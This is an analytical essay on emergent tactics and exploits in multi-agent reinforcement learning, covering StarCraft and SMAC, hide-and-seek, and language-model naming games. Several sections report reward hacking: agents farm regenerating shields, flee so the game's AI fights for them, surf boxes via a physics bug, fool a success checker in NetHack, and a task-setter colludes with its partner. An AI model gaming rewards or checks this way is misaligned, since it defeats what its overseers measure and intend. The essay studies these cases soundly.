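Counting tactics, unlike watching replays, makes it possible to compare them with a random baseline and across different kinds of training. Random agents hardly ever spread out, and agents that learned together did so about 80 times as often, even after the correction for episode length. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived more than twice as long as those facing a learning one, but they spread out only slightly more often than random defenders did. Similarly, the attacker flanked in 94.0% of episodes when both sides learned, but in only 13.7% when the defenders acted at random.

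Hill concludes that the tactics came from the two sides adapting to each other. The counts fit that conclusion, but they don't distinguish what the defenders had learned from what the attacks required. A random attacker rarely threatens both sides of the board at once, so defenders facing it have little reason to spread out, even if they know how. A researcher could test what they had learned by putting both groups of trained defenders against the same set of attackers and counting how often each group spread out when flanked.

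The counts also can't show that the defenders were working together, because several could end up in the same lane if each had learned on its own to move towards the most dangerous unit. The same uncertainty applies to hit-and-run in groups of BiCNet's units.

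## What unwanted behaviour did the same kind of training produce?

The kind of training that taught BiCNet's units cover attacks reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including useless behaviour. The researchers who built SMAC, a set of StarCraft II battles that became a standard benchmark, encountered two examples. Their 2019 paper mentions neither. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised the people working on them, includes first-hand accounts of both.

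### Letting the enemy's shields grow back

SMAC's standard reward increases with every point of health or shields that the enemies lose, with bonuses for kills and for victory. Protoss units, such as Zealots, have shields that attackers must deplete before they can damage the unit's health. The shields grow back if nobody damages the unit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of the SMAC paper, told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams stopped killing Protoss enemies even when they could. Instead, they repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

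A short calculation, which is not in Samvelyan's account, shows where the extra reward comes from. Let $H_t$ be the enemies' total health and shields at step $t$. If the reward counted recoveries as well as losses, it would add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(H_t - H_{t+1}) = H_0 - H_T,$$

which can never exceed what the enemies had at the start. A reward that pays for losses and charges nothing for recoveries adds up to $H_0 - H_T + G$, where $G$ is everything the enemies regained along the way. A team can go on increasing $G$ for as long as the battle lasts.

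Training usually counts later rewards for less, which discourages waiting. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* reduces a reward by 1% for every step of delay in its experiments. In the released benchmark's battle against five Zealots, shooting down one Zealot's shields is worth 1 point, a kill 0.2 and victory 4. If a single Zealot is left, with no shields and one shot from death, killing it now earns about 4.2 points. Waiting $k$ steps for the shields to return, shooting them down and then killing it earns about $5.2 \times 0.99^k$, which is more only if $k$ is 21 or less. If all five Zealots are still alive in that condition, killing them is worth 5 points and their regrown shields another 5, so waiting earns more for up to 68 steps. The calculation ignores the danger from Zealots that are still fighting, but it shows why such a reward can favour keeping several enemies alive.

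Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit was "patched" without explaining how. The patch can't have removed all reward for damaging regrown shields, since Michalski and colleagues note that this reward can push a team's total in SMAC above the nominal maximum of 20. Perhaps the researchers only made farming shields less rewarding than winning.

### Handing the battle to the game

An obvious fix is to stop rewarding damage. SMAC has an optional reward that gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Jakob Foerster, who also co-wrote the SMAC paper, described early experiments without intermediate rewards. The score rose during training, and the researchers thought the units were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took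 over the team and fought the battle, which Foerster says it did fairly competently.

If a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1, a team that wins a share $p$ of its battles averages $2p - 1$. Untrained units that almost always lose therefore average close to −1. When units left the area, the built-in AI stepped in, so if it won half of the same battles, running away would raise the average to 0. Leaving was also easier to learn than fighting well enough to average 0, because each unit only had to keep walking instead of learning whom to shoot, when to retreat and how to work with the others. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in.

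Samvelyan and Foerster were involved in the work, so there is little reason to doubt that both behaviours occurred. But their accounts are short and omit how many training runs went wrong and what share of battles the teams won. The order is also unclear, since Dharna and colleagues place the second exploit after the first was fixed, while Foerster places it in the first experiments.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

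The best-documented mixture of wanted and unwanted behaviour comes from a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

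An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns anything. After that, each hider gets +1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10. No part of the reward depends directly on boxes or ramps.

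Both teams learned through self-play, and as many as six phases of strategy and counter-strategy followed.

| Phase | Episodes of training | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start | The reward for seeing or staying unseen |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock the boxes | About 25 million | Seekers that chase well |
| Seekers push ramps against the forts and jump in | About 100 million | Forts that block their view |
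| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million | Seekers that use ramps |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million | Ramps they can no longer move |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still | Seekers that ride boxes |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. The fifth, which they call box surfing, depends on a peculiarity of the simulation. A person walks by pushing backwards against the ground. Someone standing on a box can't drive it forwards by pulling at it, because every pull on the box comes with an equal and opposite pull on the person. In the simulation, an agent's movement command applies a force to the agent from outside, whether or not its feet are on the ground. If the agent is also holding the box underneath it, the two accelerate together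 at

$$a = \frac{F}{m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}}},$$

leaving friction aside.

The hiders' defence in the last phase was only partly effective. They kept losing reward after discovering it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, which is evidence that teammates divided the work.

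In early versions of the game, the play area had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game, where no seeker could use it.

The strategies that appeared depended heavily on how the researchers built the world. With randomly placed walls, all six phases appeared even with one agent on each side. Without walls, one-against-one games stopped after two phases, and in most of those versions the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields, much like the early exploit. When the researchers restricted what the critic could see during training but used the same amount of compute, the seekers learned to use ramps and the hiders never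 learned to defend against them.

### What separates a tactic from an exploit?

A cover attack and shield farming can both raise a reward based on damage, so training strengthens them. On this view, people call one a tactic and the other an exploit only because of what they wanted the units to do. The gap between the reward and what the researchers wanted is easy to measure for shield farming, because SMAC's measure of a method is the share of battles it wins. A team still farming shields when time runs out has lost, however much reward it has collected.

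The units that ran out of bounds are harder to explain on this view. They were rewarded for winning, which is also what the researchers measured, so the behaviour would not have shown up in either the reward or the win rate. The researchers objected because they wanted the learning units to do the fighting, but they had not built that requirement into the simulator. The view still explains this case, but only if what people wanted includes how a team wins as well as whether it wins.

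Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, but call the boundary fuzzy. If the SMAC researchers had penalized units for leaving the area instead of changing what happened there, the collection would have listed the same behaviour as a fault in the reward.

Box surfing conflicts with the physics that the simulator was supposed to imitate, so we can predict that a robot trained this way could not surf on a real box. That shows a fault in the software, but it doesn't settle whether to call the behaviour itself a bug. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six phases in their main result, and in their discussion they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. The hiders' final strategy of locking the boxes in advance looks like sensible planning, but it was a response to the same fault.

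People can also reject a solution that doesn't exploit a bug. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a single learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds on the real machine, partly by using coils meant for another purpose. Nobody had told it to limit mechanical strain on the reactor, and using the coils this way caused so much strain that the physicists asked the researchers never to do it again. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

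Training can also produce unwanted cooperation. In a method called PAIRED, one network sets tasks for two others, one of which is its partner. The task-setter and its partner share a reward that grows with the partner's lead over the third network. The aim is to set tasks that are difficult but possible. When researchers tried this on simulated robots, the task-setter seemed to push harder against the third network's robot and make things easier for its partner's robot. They didn't fully establish how it told the two apart. Dharna and colleagues call this collusion. In a cover attack, one agent also makes things easier for another because they share a reward.

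The cover attack could also count as exploiting a weakness in the environment. It relies on a scripted enemy that keeps changing targets, which BiCNet's Dragoons led back and forth. Peng and colleagues had no reason to object, since they wanted to beat the built-in AI, and human players use similar tricks.

A surprising solution is not necessarily an exploit. Baker and colleagues tried a variant in which seekers gain points and hiders lose points whenever a seeker collects food. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers liked this unexpected solution and present it as further evidence that competition produces complex behaviour.

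Most of the labels therefore reflect what people wanted, though they often hadn't fully decided what that was until the agents did something that forced them to. Whether a behaviour improves the result the researchers measure doesn't depend on taste, and neither does whether it persists once they correct a known fault. Shield farming doesn't improve the measured result. Running out of bounds does, but it disappears once the fault is corrected, as does box surfing.

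### Which behaviours get reported

Behaviour that resembles human skill is easy to notice. StarCraft players already have words for kiting and focused fire, so a researcher who sees them in a replay can recognize them, describe them and print a picture. If the units shuffle in a pattern that no player would use, the researcher may have nothing obvious to write, even if the pattern helps the units win. The SMAC paper's advice on evaluation reflects this, since it recommends reporting win rates over several training runs but only suggests that researchers can use replays to comment on "interesting behaviours observed".

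Unwanted behaviour can disappear from the record even earlier, because researchers who discover an exploit usually change the reward or the environment and train again. The published results then come from a setup where the exploit no longer works. The 2019 SMAC paper includes a picture of Stalkers kiting Zealots but does not report that earlier teams of agents had farmed shields or abandoned the battle.

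Selective publication can make exploits look much rarer than they are. Suppose that, out of 100 training runs, 10 produce a recognizable tactic and 10 produce an exploit. If researchers publish half of the tactics and one in ten of the exploits, readers will see five tactics for every exploit. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

*AI Finds A Way* can't show how often training goes wrong, because it leaves out runs where nothing surprising happened. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, which supports their claim that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally.

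Researchers also draw their examples from a small set of environments. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) observes that many multi-agent reinforcement learning papers use only one environment and that the same SMAC maps recur. It raises the question of how far the field has already overfitted to them. Kiting may therefore seem like a common product of multi-agent training partly because so many researchers train on a map designed to require it.

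Baker and colleagues measured and reported their agents' behaviour better than most. They tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, plotted three separate training runs, and listed several exploits in the same paper as the successes. Their figures still needed interpretation because, as they point out, the distance a box moves doesn't show which way the agents moved it, or why.

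Measurements can also hide an exploit completely. In one of the newer cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers trained a single agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. Part of the reward came from a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent's measured success rate was 40%, far higher than that of earlier methods. When the researchers examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic mould, which made nearby monsters appear as random other creatures. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit, so the lack of reported exploits was poor evidence that the task had none.

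## In what sense are these cases of emergence?

Mordatch and Abbeel put "emergence" in their paper's title. Peng and colleagues added it to theirs after first posting the paper in March 2017. The original title ended "for Learning to Play StarCraft Combat Games", and a later version has the subtitle "Emergence of Human-level Coordination". Neither group defined the word. Scientists and philosophers use it in at least three senses, and the language and the tactics fit some of these much better than others.

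### A pattern that the parts lack

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear". For example, physicists had every law needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

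Anderson's main example is broken symmetry. The laws that govern molecules are the same for left and right. An ammonia molecule flips between a pyramid and its mirror image about 30 billion times a second, so neither shape lasts. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and every one that a living organism makes spirals the same way. A large system can therefore stay in a state that is less symmetrical than the laws behind it.

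The invented language broke a symmetry too. Swapping two of the 20 symbols would change nothing in the agents' world or their reward, yet after training one symbol meant red and another meant "go to". The largest world needed nine words, and there are 20 × 19 × … × 12, or about 61 billion, ways to assign a different symbol to each word, all of which would earn the same reward.

The language fits less well if emergence means a collective pattern that no part contains. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents all ran copies of one network, so each trained agent could both speak and understand the whole language and lacked only a partner to use it with. Hit-and-run doesn't fit at all, since BiCNet also learned it with one unit. The cover attack fits best, because each Dragoon only runs or shoots, and the rotation exists only in the combination of their actions. Focused fire is also a relation between units,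 though a weaker one, because several units can share a target without responding to one another.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) count a collective pattern as emergence only if it allows a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. The list of words partly meets this requirement, because a person who knows which symbol means green can predict where the listener will go without examining its network. The rule "the unit under attack runs and the others shoot" might do the same for the cover attack, but Peng and colleagues didn't measure how often their units followed it.

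### A pattern that only a simulation reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state. This definition needs no mysterious new forces.

He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict forever, such as the glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. But nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino, which starts with just five living cells. People had to run it to learn that it stops growing after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

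For Bedau, this is a fact about the system, not about human limits, since even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson and others that a definition based on what people can't derive describes only people's knowledge. *Varieties of Emergence* accepts such a definition and calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the low-level principles. This is close to the "not foreseen" sense of "not trained for".

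A result can be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition even if researchers foresaw it, as another of his examples shows. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents search for resources, reproduce and pass on their strategies with random mutations. In experiments with fixed mutation rates, populations had done best near a range of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 100. Bedau and his co-workers predicted that if agents could also inherit their mutation rates, evolution would drive the rates into that range, and it did. Bedau counts this result as weakly emergent.

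In the 2017 experiments, the rules for the parts include the training procedure, and the starting conditions include the random numbers in the untrained network. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out which symbol will mean red is to run the training. Pencil and paper are enough to work out other features, such as the advantage of waiting at the centre of the landmarks or the speed a unit needs for hit-and-run. But calculating that a behaviour would help doesn't establish that agents will learn it. For example, Usunier and colleagues' units never learned to retreat when badly hurt, although retreating would have helped them.

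Both the language and the tactics therefore plausibly count as weakly emergent. This is a modest conclusion, because Bedau considers weak emergence "rampant" in complex systems, and shield farming would qualify as easily as the cover attack.

### An ability that appears suddenly with scale

Research on language models usually follows Wei and colleagues (2022) in calling an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

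Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps may come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probability of getting each symbol right improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. If accuracy per symbol rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%.

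That doesn't seem to explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes later work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of size. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with a smooth metric.

Neither of the 2017 results is emergent in this sense, because neither group reported training a series of networks of increasing size. The cover attack did appear only above a threshold, but the threshold was in the enemy's strength, not the size of the network.

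Krakauer and colleagues also note a looser usage, in which researchers call an ability emergent if they did not explicitly train the model for it. The 2017 claims are closest to this usage, and the four senses of "not trained for" show how far it applies.

### The four senses applied

In the table, "yes" means that the behaviour was "not trained for" in the sense given at the top of the column.

| Behaviour | No demonstrations | No reward for the behaviour itself | No design choice that favours it | Not foreseen |
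|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented language | Yes. Training used no human text or recordings. | Partly. No term paid for a particular word, but one paid for messages that revealed the speaker's goal. | No. The agents couldn't see each other, and the researchers adjusted the set-up to encourage composition. | No. The researchers wanted such a language, though details such as words for positions surprised them. |
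| Hit-and-run | Yes. The units learned from their own battles. | Yes. The reward counted lost health, however the units moved. | No. Ranged units faced an enemy that had to come close to attack. | Doubtful. Peng and colleagues call it a common tactic among human players. |
| Cover attack | Yes. The recordings used in training showed what the enemy did, not what the units should do. | Yes. No term paid a unit for drawing fire. | No. Training added up the units' scores, and the enemy kept changing targets. | Unclear. Peng and colleagues knew the tactic from real battlefields but reported no prediction. |
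| Focused fire | Yes. No example showed the units which enemy to shoot. | Yes. A point of damage earned the same whether or not units shared a target. | No. The network grouped nearby units, which limited wasted shots. | Probably no. Usunier and colleagues' units had learned it the year before. |

The evidence is weakest in the last column. Peng and colleagues could recognise the tactics, which they describe as ones that experienced players already use, but this doesn't show that they expected the agents to learn them.

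The "no" entries under design choices weaken the case for emergence less than they appear to, because a designer can favour a behaviour by accident. Peng and colleagues decided to add up the units' scores, but they did not control how StarCraft's built-in AI selected its targets.

### Were the behaviours trained for indirectly?

A sceptic can accept every "yes" in the table and still argue that the researchers trained the agents for these behaviours. The argument has two premises.

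1. In the environment that the designers built, the behaviour earns more reward than what the agents would otherwise do.
2. Training changes the agents in whatever way increases their reward.

It follows that training favoured the behaviour, so the designers trained the agents for it, if only indirectly. If this deflationary argument is right, the word "emergent" describes nothing special here. Krakauer and colleagues give the argument some support by observing that people rarely call an engineered system emergent, since somebody designed or trained it to produce the behaviour.

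The first premise is sound for the main behaviours, as the earlier calculations for signalling, hit-and-run and focused fire show. The second is true only as a tendency. Training improves the agents' current behaviour in small steps, so it can miss a better one, as it did when Lowe and colleagues' speaker repeated one message whatever the colour. The conclusion still holds for behaviours that training did strengthen, but these include shield farming, which SMAC's designers had to patch. A behaviour can therefore be "trained for indirectly" whether or not the designers wanted or expected it.

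Defenders of the word "emergent" can reply that a designer can know the reward without knowing which of many high-scoring behaviours will appear. Go is a good test because its rules are public and the goal is to win. Dharna and colleagues recount that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 broke so many conventions that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, rediscovered corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own.

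AlphaGo Zero is evidence for both sides. It found new sequences of moves, which shows that even experts who know the goal and the rules can't work out all the best play. It also rediscovered sequences that humans already played, which suggests that a game can lead very different learners to the same patterns. This may also be why BiCNet's units learned tactics that players already knew.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, offer a way to tell when the reply succeeds. They separate social norms from behaviour forced by the situation. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water source, but that doesn't make drinking there a norm. One of their tests is to run a system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes. They cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms, repeatedly setting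 prices in a simulated market, learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The prices they reached varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Nobody has reported this test for the 2017 systems, but some of the results are fairly predictable. The symbol for red should differ between runs, because all the symbols are equivalent. Hit-and-run should keep its basic form, because a ranged unit facing a slower melee enemy has few alternatives that work as well. The reply is therefore strong for the vocabulary and weak for hit-and-run. Even for the vocabulary, it is weaker than the figure of 61 billion possible languages makes it seem. Those languages differ only in which symbol has which meaning, so a designer who expected one word for each colour, action and agent would have foreseen everything except which symbol went with which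 meaning.

Mordatch and Abbeel's experiments without symbols further challenge both arguments. The agents had the same kinds of goal throughout, but they pointed, guided or pushed depending on what they could perceive, so the goals alone don't determine the behaviour. A sceptic can answer that the first premise covers the environment as well as the reward, and that the agents used the quickest method available in each condition. Shifting gaze takes one step, while walking to the landmark takes many.

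This answer works well for pushing. If the receiver can perceive neither symbols nor other agents, force is the only way to get it to the right landmark, and a designer who listed the options could have predicted this. The answer also works for guiding, because the guide shared the reward for the receiver's arrival.

Pointing is harder to explain this way. With three landmarks, the agents could have used six codes, including one in which a look at the red landmark meant the green one. All six would have earned the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain why the agents used the direct code, in which the sender looks at the intended landmark. Perhaps that code was the easiest for their network to learn.

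The cover attack also depends on more than the reward formula. The formula was the same for weak and strong Zerglings, but only the strong ones led to cover attacks. The best version of the tactic also depends on whether the enemy keeps changing targets or sticks to one, so a designer who knew the reward but not the enemy's habits couldn't have said which version would work best. A designer who knew both could predict the rotation fairly easily, but not how strong a Zergling must be to provoke it. The sceptic has the better case here, provided that "the environment" includes how the enemy chooses its targets.

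### Conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language models can also settle on conventions that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents are paired at random and each picks one of ten letters as a name. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

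The game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group, but every group reached it. With three of the four models, the group settled on a shared name by the 15th population-wide round of play. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The winning name varied between runs, so these groups broke a symmetry much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did.

The groups also had preferences that single agents lacked. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M with no history, they picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By an agent's third interaction, the figure was 56.3%, and the groups went on to favour M. This happened because agents responded unevenly to failure. After two failed rounds with one sequence of names, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with Q and M swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. This fits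 Anderson's idea better than anything in the 2017 papers, because the researchers tested the agents individually and found that they lacked the preference.

A few committed agents, which kept using a different name, could sometimes overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run in which six committed agents among 24 replaced an established name within 162 interactions. It also reports that the models that converged did so two to 28 times as fast as the simple programmed agents in the classical naming game, which need a median of 2,076 interactions.

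The speed may be partly due to strategies the language models learned in training. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed 14 models the game's rules ten times each and asked whether they recognised the situation. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the groups may only be reproducing research described in the models' training data.

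In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the game was presented to each model as having a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would never have agreed. They add that memorised research can't explain why groups developed preferences that differed between models, or why minorities could reverse a convention. This is a good defence of the group-level results, but the agents' individual habits, such as repeating a name that worked, may still come partly from human text.

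Group size also affects how arbitrary the result is. Anagnou and Salge summarise a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word, so the convention fails Anagnou and Salge's test of settling on different outcomes. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, with simulated stand-ins replacing the models in large groups. Some groups may also be too large to agree. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports De Marzo and colleagues' finding that language-model agents can agree on an arbitrary choice between two options only below a critical group size, which depends on the model.

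In the naming game, agents have to agree on only one name. *From Signals to Structure* set a task closer to Mordatch and Abbeel's. Two copies of the model GPT-5.4 mini had to invent a code over 200 rounds. The sender saw four objects that differed in colour, shape and size, and sent a short string of letters to tell the receiver which one was the target. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from a record of recent rounds and, in some versions, from private notes.

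With 25 possible messages and a private notebook, the pair averaged 86.7% accuracy in the last 50 rounds, where guessing would give 25%. Without the notebook, they averaged 74.7%. When there were exactly eight messages for the eight objects, accuracy fell to 54.2% with or without the notebook, because the agents had no spare messages to repair early misunderstandings. Each average comes from only three to eight runs.

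The agents mostly memorised messages for whole objects, even though they could already use languages that combine words. Most senders used six or fewer different messages for the eight objects, so some objects shared a message. In one exception, the sender assigned A to red, B to small, C to blue, D to circle and E to square in its notebook. That code is compositional, but the sender didn't have to discover colour, shape or size, because the prompt described every object in those English terms. The prompt also included instructions to develop consistent conventions, with a distinct code for each object.

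Language-model agents therefore don't show emergence in the "no demonstrations" sense, as the 2017 agents did. They start with human words, human concepts and many examples of people coordinating. In these two experiments, the prompt also told them to seek points for matching or to build a code. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the results of games like the naming game follow largely from the payoffs researchers write into the prompt. They recommend testing groups without stated payoffs, where any convention would depend more on what the models learned in training.
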